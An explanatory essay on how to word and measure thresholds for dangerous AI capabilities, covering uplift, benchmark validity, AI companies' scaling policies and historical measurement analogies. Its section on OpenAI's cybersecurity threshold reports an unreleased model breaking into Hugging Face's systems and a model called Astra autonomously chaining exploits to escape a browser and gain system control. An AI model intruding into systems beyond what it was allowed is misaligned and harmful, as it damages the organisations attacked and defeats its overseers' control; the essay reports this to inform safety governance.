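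A committee can define uplift in advance as the difference in success rates between people using the model and a comparison group, but the comparison group's tools keep improving. A model that adds 20 percentage points over an internet search may add nothing over a free model that anyone can download. The definition therefore has to state which tools the comparison group gets and the date that list of tools reflects.

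What people care about is the outcome in the world, such as the number of hospitals that close each year because of cyberattacks. This outcome is easy to define in advance, but nobody can observe AI's effect on it until the harm has happened, and even then the figure also depends on backups, policing and the number of criminals. Until the harm happens, researchers can only model the effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine attack scenarios, each with an estimate of the risk when attackers use little or no AI. In a Delphi study, where experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change the risk in one scenario. The project also tried using language models as estimators, and one expert checked their figures for implausible values.

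The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to combine experts' estimates of factors such as the chance that each tactic in an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total risk, which gives a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure. The weak point is the link between a test score and an attacker's real chance of success. That link comes from expert judgement, and experts have no cases to judge from when no system has yet shown the capability.

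Measuring the system alone on the bottleneck steps is the best choice for an anticipatory standard. Developers can pay for uplift studies when a system's scores on those steps begin to rise. Outcome models are more useful for choosing which steps to test than for testing a system.

### How valid existing tests are

Research on AI tests in general suggests that many of them skip part of this chain. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. The first level, the background concept, is everything people might mean by, say, "hacking ability". The second, the systematised concept, is an explicit definition tied to things that testers can observe. The third is the instruments, meaning the tasks and scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements themselves.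 Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instruments, so nobody can tell exactly what a test measures. In the hospital example, the steps, obstacles and abilities in the table supply the systematised concept, and hospital managers and police officers can argue about that table without reading any code.

The paper makes an argument and presents no data of its own, but its seven kinds of evidence for validity are a useful checklist. A committee can gather most of them before the capability exists. It can ask whether the test looks reasonable to experts (*face* validity), whether it covers everything important (*content*), and what consequences its use would have (*consequential*). It can check whether scores fit a known hypothesis, such as that experienced penetration testers will outscore students (*hypothesis*). It can use weaker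 systems to check whether scores agree with those on similar tests (*convergent*) and differ from those on unrelated ones (*discriminant*). Only *predictive* validity, which is whether scores predict events outside the test, requires real cases of the capability.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading research conferences. Keyword, automatic and manual screening reduced 46,114 articles to 445, and a team of 29 experts answered 21 questions about each. Most of the articles, 78.2 per cent, defined what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

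These figures are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review, including many tests for dangerous capabilities. Still, Bean and colleagues show how a convenient source of questions can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the scores do not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

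Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed across the two groups about as well as within each group, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. In a statistical model of the agreement between benchmarks, sharing a scoring format mattered more than sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively.

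Weak agreement does not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. Desai and colleagues also left out tasks with more than one exchange, which excludes most intrusion tests. But a committee can easily copy their method by running its intrusion test and an ordinary programming test on the same twenty models. If both tests produce the same ranking, the intrusion test may be measuring general programming skill, in which case a high score would be weak evidence of hacking skill in particular.

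### Defining by function

A committee can define a dangerous system by how developers built it or by what it enables people to do, and the NIST draft does both. It covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and generally learn by self-supervision, meaning from unlabelled data. The models must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to make weapons.

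The technical half will become outdated sooner. A model with five billion parameters could do everything in the second half and still fall outside the definition. NIST acknowledges that people can misuse many smaller, specialised models, and that the relationship between a model's size and its capabilities is uncertain. Similarly, a standard for "language models that exploit software flaws" would miss the voice system that gains access by phoning the help desk. A standard for "systems that let an outsider reach protected records" would cover both, along with methods nobody has thought of yet. Some biosecurity rules define dangerous organisms by function for the same reason.

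The drawback of such a definition is that it is vague. An engineer can count a model's parameters in a minute, but people can disagree about what "substantially" means. If a model raises novices' success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, its critics can say that it doubles the danger, while its developer can say that 90 per cent of novices still fail. Wording like "a competent security team" is also vague. A committee can reduce the vagueness by attaching a dated, replaceable list of tasks to the definition and by ruling on borderline cases in advance. For example, it could decide whether a system counts as reaching the records unnoticed if the security team sees an alert but mistakes it for a fault.

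## Wording the threshold: what happened to those written since 2023

Since September 2023, AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities that no model had at the time, using disputable words such as "substantially". Models have since come close to several of these thresholds, and OpenAI has judged that one of its models crossed one. The thresholds are therefore definitions that were written in advance and later tested on real models, though they are not standards, because the companies wrote them for themselves and could change them whenever they liked.

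### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Language models were then "essentially chat interfaces" (Anthropic, 2026), and the policy had to cover risks that did not exist yet. Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

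OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar policies, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and requires safeguards even during development.

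OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in its work. It also limited the list to capabilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the capability can be measured. It moved nuclear weapons to a secondary list, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. A company can therefore drop a capability from its list of thresholds because it is hard to test, even if the harm would be enormous.

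### What a year of use changed

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, lists nine versions in less than three years and gives reasons for most of the changes.

One of Anthropic's original thresholds, for autonomous replication and adaptation, lasted only until October 2024. It covered, roughly, a model's ability to copy itself, find resources and keep running without human help. Reaching it would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3 safeguards at the levels it had first considered. It is reasonable to write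 a placeholder like this early, but the document should label it as a placeholder and state what evidence would justify replacing it.

The tests in the first version did not last either. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own compliance and found that its testers had replaced the specified autonomy tasks with others they thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. They had finished one round of tests three days late because they were improving their elicitation. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. But testers had to depart from the text to get good measurements, which suggests that the method was fixed too soon.

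Anthropic responded by removing the tests from its policy. Version 2.0 instead requires an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. The company argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or may be stricter than the threshold itself, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The new requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, but outsiders can no longer look up which test result would count as crossing a threshold.

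In March 2025 the company also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It had concluded that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, and it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The change removed a deadline that had forced the company to plan ahead, though its account of how capabilities develop is sensible.

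### The biological threshold

Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic began with tests that were quick and easy to run. Once its models passed most of them, it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It couldn't make a strong case that the risk was high either, since a model may answer questions about laboratory work correctly and still be of little use to a beginner whose experiment keeps failing. In May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models anyway. These include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.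 Anthropic says it generally takes this approach when a model is clearly near a threshold but nobody can tell whether it has crossed it.

Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work. In February 2026 the company reported that the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models come out before such studies end. Suppose a trial takes a year from planning to analysis and a better model appears every four months. The results then describe a model three generations old. If that model helped beginners a great deal, the newer ones probably do too. But a slow trial can hardly ever show that current models are safe, because they may be dangerous even if the older one had little effect.

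Anthropic concluded that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and called the region around the biological threshold a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic's own uncertainty was enough to justify a precaution within the company, but it was a weak argument for imposing the same burden on everyone else.

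Anthropic blames the immature science of evaluation, which is part of the explanation. The wording is another part, because even a perfect trial could not have settled how much help counts as "significant".

The wording of the company's higher threshold, for weapons that nobody has made before, has improved. The March 2025 version referred to substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) covered systems able to "significantly help" threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The weapons had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold to match the danger it had in mind more closely. It now covers a model that can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to making such weapons. A well-resourced team using the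 model could do work that would otherwise require "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

Notes to the new text explain most of its vague words. The team might have millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The small number of specialists might be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world where the best available AI models are those of 2023.

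The rewrite lowered the damage required to a level comparable to that of COVID-19, where the older text required far more. It also made the threshold harder to reach in another respect, because a model that halves a team's working time without replacing its missing specialist could have met the old wording but probably does not meet the new one. The new version is more useful to testers, who can check whether a team with the model and no specialist gets as far as a team that has one.

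### A threshold that a model crossed

OpenAI decided that a model had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and exploit them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Astra was one reason. Another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to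 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI published the formal finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a fresh set from 20 severe flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It produced a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

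The published evidence thus concerns browsers and one operating system. Whether that amounts to "many" critical systems is debatable, and a company in a hurry could have insisted on evidence from ten more before acting. The vague threshold worked in this case because OpenAI interpreted it cautiously and started acting while still unsure whether it had been met. Not every company covered by an industry-wide standard can be assumed to do the same.

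The instruction attached to the threshold was less clear. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, the company continued some of Astra's training and evaluation under stricter controls while it moved other work to more secure systems. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place and four days before the formal finding. Whether this met the requirement depends on whether the duty to halt starts with a suspicion or a finding, and on how much work "further development" covers.

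OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but in August 2026 it was still planning the update. Like Anthropic with ASL-4, it had put off specifying the safeguards for the highest level until it knew more, and then had to work them out in a few weeks with the model already in training.

### The European rule

Governments have begun to build on these policies, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to set risk tiers for the main dangers in advance. They must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached.

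A signatory whose model reaches the top tier must therefore write another tier above it. In effect, the code restores the kind of deadline that Anthropic dropped in March 2025 and requires signatories to keep writing tiers for capabilities their models do not yet have.

The rule ensures that an unreached tier exists, but companies write their own tiers, which may not be useful. One company could meet the requirement with a tier so extreme that no model would reach it until long after the danger had begun. Another could keep a phrase such as "significantly help" and name a test that supposedly measures it. A common standard would have to supply the wording that the code leaves to each company.

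### What a threshold has to state

The table compares five company thresholds on three points that affect any test result. It covers only what the threshold and its notes specify.

| Threshold | Who acts | Compared with what | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams | Not stated | "Moderately resourced" |
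| Anthropic, novel weapons (since May 2026) | A team with, for example, recent doctorates from leading programmes | A world with only the AI models of 2023 | Millions of dollars, for example |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High (2025) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical (2025) | The model, with tools | Not stated | Not stated |

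The actor matters because the same model can greatly help a student but be useless to a professor. All five thresholds specify an actor, though "basic technical background" could describe either a chemistry graduate with a year of laboratory experience or a programmer with none.

The baseline should have a fixed date, as in any measurement of uplift. If each model is compared only with the one before it, small steps can add up to a large danger without any of them crossing the threshold. But with a fixed baseline, a developer may have to restrict a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. OpenAI deals with this in a separate provision. Its 2021 baseline still determines whether a model has crossed the threshold, but if another company releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided that it acknowledges the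 change publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other company. This is good drafting because competitors' releases can change the response without changing the measurement.

Resources include money, time, equipment and, for the model, computing power. A team that fails in a week may succeed in a year. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold sets no limit on computing power. A model that needs ten million dollars' worth to find one flaw could therefore meet the threshold just as one that needs fifty dollars' worth could, although only the cheaper model would change what ordinary criminals can do.

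None of the five thresholds gives a success rate. Each describes what a model "can" or "could" do, or enable someone else to do, which might mean once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time. One success in a hundred may be far too many for a weapon that could kill millions, but may not matter for an intrusion into an office network. The right rate depends on the harm, so the drafters have to choose one for each threshold.

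Finally, a threshold needs a rule for unclear evidence. In the biological case and the Astra case, the evidence was unclear when the companies made their decisions, and both chose to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. A standard should require this, because the next company may prefer to wait for proof.

### One threshold rewritten

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is the vaguest of the four biological thresholds in the table. A committee that followed these rules might replace "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" with the clause below. Its numbers are invented, and its proxy tasks would be harmless laboratory procedures that need similar skills.

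> A model meets this threshold if it raises novices' success rate on the listed proxy tasks by at least 15 percentage points. A novice has a degree in a natural science and less than six months of laboratory experience. Each novice works alone for eight weeks in a standard teaching laboratory, with $5,000 for supplies. The comparison group may use the internet and any AI model released before 2024. The other group may also use the model under test, with its safeguards removed. If the upper bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 15 points or more, the developer must apply the required safeguards until a further trial puts the upper bound below 15. A result covers the model tested and any model that scores no higher on the listed quick tests.

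A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose the committee runs the trial with 80 people in each group. In the comparison group 16 succeed, which is 20 per cent, and in the group with the model 24 succeed, which is 30 per cent. The difference is 10 points. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have shifted it, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 80 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 80) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points.

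The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −3 to 23 points. The result is therefore compatible with no help and with help well above the threshold. Under the original wording, the developer could report that the trial found no statistically significant effect and do nothing more. The clause requires the developer to apply the safeguards because the interval includes 15.

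To settle the matter with a larger trial, the committee would need about 570 people in each group, enough to get the whole interval below 15 when the observed difference is 10. At eight weeks per person, that is roughly 175 years of labour for one model. Nobody is likely to pay for this while better models keep appearing, so the outcome for any model near the threshold will usually depend on the rule about unclear evidence.

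The drawback of the rule is false alarms. With 80 people per group, a model that adds nothing passes if the two groups do equally well, since the interval then ends at about 12 points, below the 15-point threshold. But a model that truly adds 5 points would fail about two times in three. Developers would object, with some justification. They could reduce the problem by paying for larger trials, which the clause encourages. If the committee finds this many false alarms unacceptable, it can raise the threshold or accept a narrower interval, and do so openly before any particular product is at stake.

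The last sentence of the clause is its weakest part. It lets a result carry over to later models that score no higher on the quick tests, which deals with trials that finish too late. But models already pass most of the quick tests Anthropic used. Once they all score near the top, equal scores no longer indicate equal ability, so the committee would need harder tests before it could rely on this sentence.

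### Learning or retreat

People disagree about what the revisions to these policies mean. Anthropic presents its changes as expected for a "living document" about a fast-moving technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the February 2026 version "broke promises that many people relied upon" in making important decisions.

The change he objects to concerns what Anthropic must do when a model reaches a threshold. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 separates the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations,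 for example if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

Anthropic mainly argues that a careful company that stops by itself may leave AI development to careless ones, which may make the world less safe. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, adds in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was.

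Each description fits different revisions. The new wording for novel weapons came from a better understanding of the danger, and it gives testers more information than the old wording did. The end of the autonomy threshold is harder to classify. Anthropic decided that the capability was less dangerous than it had assumed. That could reflect learning, but a company that merely wanted to avoid the safeguards would say the same thing. Rewriting a threshold has not always let Anthropic avoid it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in April and July 2026 the company reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in November it determined that it had met the threshold.

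The February 2026 change was a retreat from a commitment, but it may have been the right decision. Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: the ambiguity of the thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. Only the first concerns measurement. The other two would have applied even if every test had given a clear result, so better drafting would not have removed them.

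A standards committee can make such changes easier to judge by putting the threshold and the required action in separate clauses and giving the reasons for each. If the committee later raises the threshold from 15 points to 25, readers can check whether new evidence about novices or proxy tasks supports the higher figure. If it instead weakens the safeguards because competitors have none, the threshold stays the same, and the public can see that the model has crossed it.

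## How earlier fields measured beyond the reach of their instruments

The draft clause for known weapons relies on quick tests, so it stops working once every model scores near the top of them. This is called saturation, when a test or scale no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones. A committee that wants its standard to last needs a scale that extends beyond the systems it can test today.

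Other fields have also needed standards for things they could not yet measure. Potters wanted to measure the temperature of furnaces that would destroy any thermometer, and seismologists wanted to rank earthquakes that looked alike on their instruments. European regulators defined a class of materials before laboratories could reliably identify it. Cryptographers had to state how well a cipher should resist attack by a computer that nobody had built.

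### Furnaces too hot for a thermometer

A mercury thermometer works only up to 356 °C, where mercury boils, but pottery kilns reach around 1,000 °C. According to the V&A, the London museum of design, eighteenth-century factories relied on skilled workers to estimate the heat, and the results were inconsistent.

In 1782 the English potter Josiah Wedgwood published a substitute, the clay pyrometer. Clay shrinks when heated above red heat and stays shrunken after it cools. Wedgwood moulded small pieces of clay to fit the widest gap of a brass gauge that narrowed towards one end (Royal Society, 2023). After firing, a piece fitted further along the gauge, where an engraved scale gave the heat in degrees Wedgwood.

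This was enough for a potter who wanted to repeat a successful firing. Other people wanted the temperature in Fahrenheit, and Wedgwood could not compare his clay directly with a mercury thermometer because the clay scale began well above the boiling point of mercury. In 1784, as the Linda Hall Library recounts, he linked the two using the expansion of silver, which could be compared with mercury at low temperatures and with clay at higher ones. The link was sound only if silver and clay each changed size at a steady rate with temperature. Wedgwood concluded that his zero lay at 1,077.5 °F and that each of his degrees equalled 130 °F.

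On the clay scale, silver melted at 28 degrees. His conversion therefore gave

1,077.5 + (28 × 130) = 4,717.5 °F, or about 2,600 °C.

Silver melts at about 1,763 °F, or 962 °C, so Wedgwood's figure was nearly 3,000 °F too high. The error grew further up the scale, where he put the melting point of wrought iron at 21,637 °F, almost 19,000 °F above a later measurement. His scale had 240 degrees, and silver is liquid above the 28th, so the silver link could have covered at most the lowest eighth of the scale, and he extrapolated the rest.

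It is risky to assume that a material expands steadily, even at ordinary temperatures. Lecture notes from NYU compare thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all marked to agree at 0 and 100 °C. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Checking a scale at two points does not show that it is right between them, let alone beyond them.

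The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). It is puzzling because nobody had a correct furnace thermometer to prove Wedgwood wrong. Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* calls his pyrometer "the only game in town" for scientists across Europe and reports that real doubts emerged only after his death in 1795.

The French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau then built a pyrometer from platinum, which stays solid at much higher temperatures than silver. He calibrated it against mercury at low temperatures and compared it with Wedgwood's clay at higher ones. He moved Wedgwood's zero down to 517 °F and reduced the size of each degree to at most 62.5 °F. These corrections put the melting point of silver at about 2,270 °F, still 500 °F too high. Guyton had also extrapolated, since his direct comparisons went no higher than the melting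 point of antimony, about 1,170 °F.

Other experimenters dropped hot metal into water or ice and calculated its temperature from the heat it gave up, or measured how much hot air expanded. In 1830 the English chemist John Frederic Daniell improved the platinum instrument and obtained 1,873 °F for the melting point of silver, only 110 °F above the modern value. Each method relied on an assumption nobody could check at furnace heat, such as that platinum expands steadily or that a metal's heat capacity stays the same. But the assumptions differed between methods, and the results were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's, an agreement that unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce.

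Scientists therefore gave up Wedgwood's conversion, although the rival methods had at first been just as poorly established. Chang calls this process mutual grounding. He compares it to the philosopher Otto Neurath's sailors, who must repair their ship at sea because they have no dry dock. Chang sets two conditions for extending a measurement, according to study questions for *From Heat Engines to Black Holes*, an NYU course that uses the book. *Conformity* requires the new scale to fit what people already know about the new range, such as which of two furnaces is hotter. *Overlap* requires the old and new scales to give consistent results wherever both work.

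A drafter can require that, beyond the range where the old and new scales overlap, at least two methods with different assumptions agree before anyone converts a reading into the quantity people care about. Until then, evaluators should report results in the new scale's own units. Potters went on using degrees Wedgwood for decades because they could still use the clay to tell whether one firing was hotter than another. The intrusion committee could likewise report that a system succeeded in 22 of 50 attempts, and leave out any estimate of its chances against a real hospital until a second method supports one.

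### Earthquakes too large for the scale

In the 1930s the American seismologist Charles Richter devised a magnitude scale based on the largest swing of the needle on one type of seismograph, adjusted for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so each step up means a swing ten times as large and, according to BBC Science Focus' *How the world's biggest earthquakes broke the Richter scale*, about 32 times as much energy. The definition sets no maximum, but in practice the readings stop rising at about 7.

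Richter's magnitude depends on waves that shake the ground about once a second, which come from small patches of the fault. A large earthquake is a long tear that spreads along a fault at a few kilometres per second, so a break of 300 kilometres takes more than a minute. Even if the tear continues for another 200 kilometres, each patch does not break much more violently, and much of the additional energy goes into slower waves. Richter's magnitude is therefore a poor measure of the tear's length.

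*A Moment Magnitude Scale* (Hanks and Kanamori, 1979) argues that three older magnitude scales stop rising once earthquakes are large enough. Two of them use one-second waves and level off near 7. The third uses slower surface waves, which raise the limit to about 8.3 but do not remove it.

Their replacement is based on the seismic moment, *M*₀, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of the fault that slipped and the average distance it slipped. The seismic moment has no ceiling, because a longer break or a bigger slip always increases it.

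The new scale also had to match the old ones where they still worked. Kanamori had estimated that an earthquake radiates energy equal to about one twenty-thousandth of its moment. He put this into an older formula linking energy to surface-wave magnitude, and obtained

log *M*₀ = 1.5 × magnitude + 16.1.

Other researchers had compared measured moments with the older magnitudes directly. For surface-wave magnitudes between 5 and about 7.5, they found the same equation. For Richter magnitudes between 3 and 7 in southern California, the last number was 16.0 instead of 16.1. Because the three equations nearly coincided, Hanks and Kanamori could use a single formula for all sizes:

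magnitude = ⅔ log *M*₀ − 10.7

The logarithm is to base 10, and the moment is in dyne-centimetres, an older unit. If a fault slips by 3 metres over an area 100 kilometres long and 15 kilometres deep, in rock of typical stiffness, its moment is about 1.35 × 10²⁷ and its magnitude is 7.4. If a fault in similar rock slips by 10 metres over an area of 1,000 by 100 kilometres, its moment is 3 × 10²⁹, about 220 times as large, and its magnitude is 9.0. Richter's method would give a reading near 7 for both.

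The rankings of real earthquakes changed when seismologists recalculated their magnitudes. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 fell from a surface-wave magnitude of 8¼ to a moment magnitude of 7.7, and Hanks and Kanamori counted more than three dozen larger earthquakes between 1904 and 1969. *Earthquake Magnitude Saturation Issue*, an online demonstration, gives the Sumatra earthquake of 2004 a surface-wave magnitude of 8.5 but a moment magnitude of 9.1, a difference that corresponds to about eight times the seismic moment.

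Even well below the ceiling, the scales agree only on average. The Desert Hot Springs earthquake of 1948 measured 6.5 on Richter's scale and 6.0 by moment, probably because the fault released unusually high stress and so produced strong one-second waves. The better measure can also take longer. Rob van der Hilst of MIT told R&D World that after a colossal earthquake seismologists sometimes wait days or weeks to analyse the vibrations of the whole Earth. A quick scale is useful in the meantime, as long as its users know where it stops working.

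The standard should state the range over which each scale is valid. Anyone who adds a new scale above that range should fit it to the old one where they overlap, so that earlier results remain usable. Saturation is obvious on an AI benchmark when models score 99 per cent, but Richter's scale saturated even though it had no maximum score. When a scale has no maximum, a warning sign is that two measures that used to rise together begin to diverge. For the Kern County earthquake of 1952, for example, Richter's method gave 7.2, while the surface-wave method gave 7.7.

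### A definition that came before its instruments

Very small particles of a substance can be stronger or more chemically reactive than larger pieces of it, and may affect the body differently. European lawmakers wanted extra safety information about such materials, so they needed a rule for deciding which ones counted. In October 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition. A material is a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, counted by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

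The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) explains that the definition counts particles so that a few large grains don't hide many tiny ones. A single grain one millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres, so a powder made of equal weights of both is half nanoparticles by mass but almost entirely nanoparticles by number. The 50 per cent figure was a convention, based on the principle that people name a material after its main component. The Commission found no scientific reason for a different figure.

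Industry, however, routinely measured its powders by mass, by volume or by the light they scattered. Linsinger, Roebben and colleagues (2012), at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined the available methods the year after the definition appeared. The trade publication Analytik NEWS reported that no single method could classify every kind of material, so laboratories would have to combine several.

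Rauscher, Roebben and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a review of the EC Recommendation for a definition*, pointed out that nobody could have validated a method for the definition before the definition existed. They found that different methods agreed well on dense, round particles of a single size but disagreed on clumps or mixtures of sizes, because the methods use different physical principles. Laboratories also disagreed with one another, since small differences in how they prepared a sample changed the result. For several methods, the centre could not find enough qualified laboratories to certify a reference material.

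A reference material is a specimen with known properties that laboratories use to check their instruments. NIST issued its first reference nanoparticles in January 2008, more than three years before the European definition. They were gold spheres about 10, 30 and 60 nanometres in diameter, intended for biomedical research. NIST's *Gold Nanoparticles, Nominal 30 nm Diameter* lists results from six techniques for the 30-nanometre spheres. Atomic force microscopy, which measures the height of dry particles with a fine tip, gave 24.9 nanometres. Transmission electron microscopy gave 27.6 nanometres. Dynamic light scattering, which infers size from how particles move in a liquid, gave up to 28.6 nanometres.

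The techniques can give different sizes without any of them being wrong. A particle moving through liquid carries a thin layer along with it, so its size in motion differs from its size when dry. NIST therefore treats each technique as measuring a separate quantity and gives each its own reference value. The highest value is 15 per cent above the lowest. If two methods differed by as much near the legal limit, one might put a powder's middle-sized particle at 93 nanometres and the other at 107, and the powder would count as a nanomaterial only by the first method.

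Laboratories used the gold spheres to check their instruments on easy specimens, but could not use them to show that they would classify a clumped industrial pigment correctly. Rauscher and colleagues found that certified materials with a known spread of sizes were still largely absent in 2014.

Lawmakers put the definition into EU rules on biocides and medical devices anyway, and from January 2020 it was mandatory in REACH, the main EU chemicals law. The food and cosmetics sectors kept their older definitions while they waited for the Commission's review, which was due by December 2014 but ended in June 2022.

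The 2022 revision kept the count and the size range. It removed an option to lower the 50 per cent threshold to as little as 1 per cent where health or environmental concerns justified it. No EU law had used the option, but stakeholders, particularly environmental and consumer groups, resisted its removal more than any other change. The Commission answered that regulators could still act on a material with fewer nanoparticles, whether or not it was called a nanomaterial. The revision also replaced a list of named carbon materials with a general rule for very thin rods and plates of any substance.

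Another change limited the count to "identifiable" particles inside clumps. This made the definition easier to enforce, but a material's status now depends partly on the equipment, because a laboratory with a better microscope may identify particles that another cannot.

The most instructive change is that regulators can now use a cheap test based on surface area only to rule materials out. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface area of 6/*d* for each unit of volume, which is 60 square metres per cubic centimetre for particles of 100 nanometres. The 2011 text let regulators classify a material as a nanomaterial if it exceeded that figure. But tiny pores inside large particles also add surface, so a material made of large particles could exceed it too. Under the new text, a material does not count as a nanomaterial if it has less than 6 square metres per cubic centimetre, which corresponds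 to spheres a micrometre across. Researchers had checked this lower limit on a large set of commercial materials.

More than eleven years after the first EU definition of a nanomaterial, the Joint Research Centre announced in *Is it a nanomaterial in the EU?* (February 2023) that the updated definition, harmonised measurement methods and counting rules were in place. The Commission still expects that no single method will ever suit every material.

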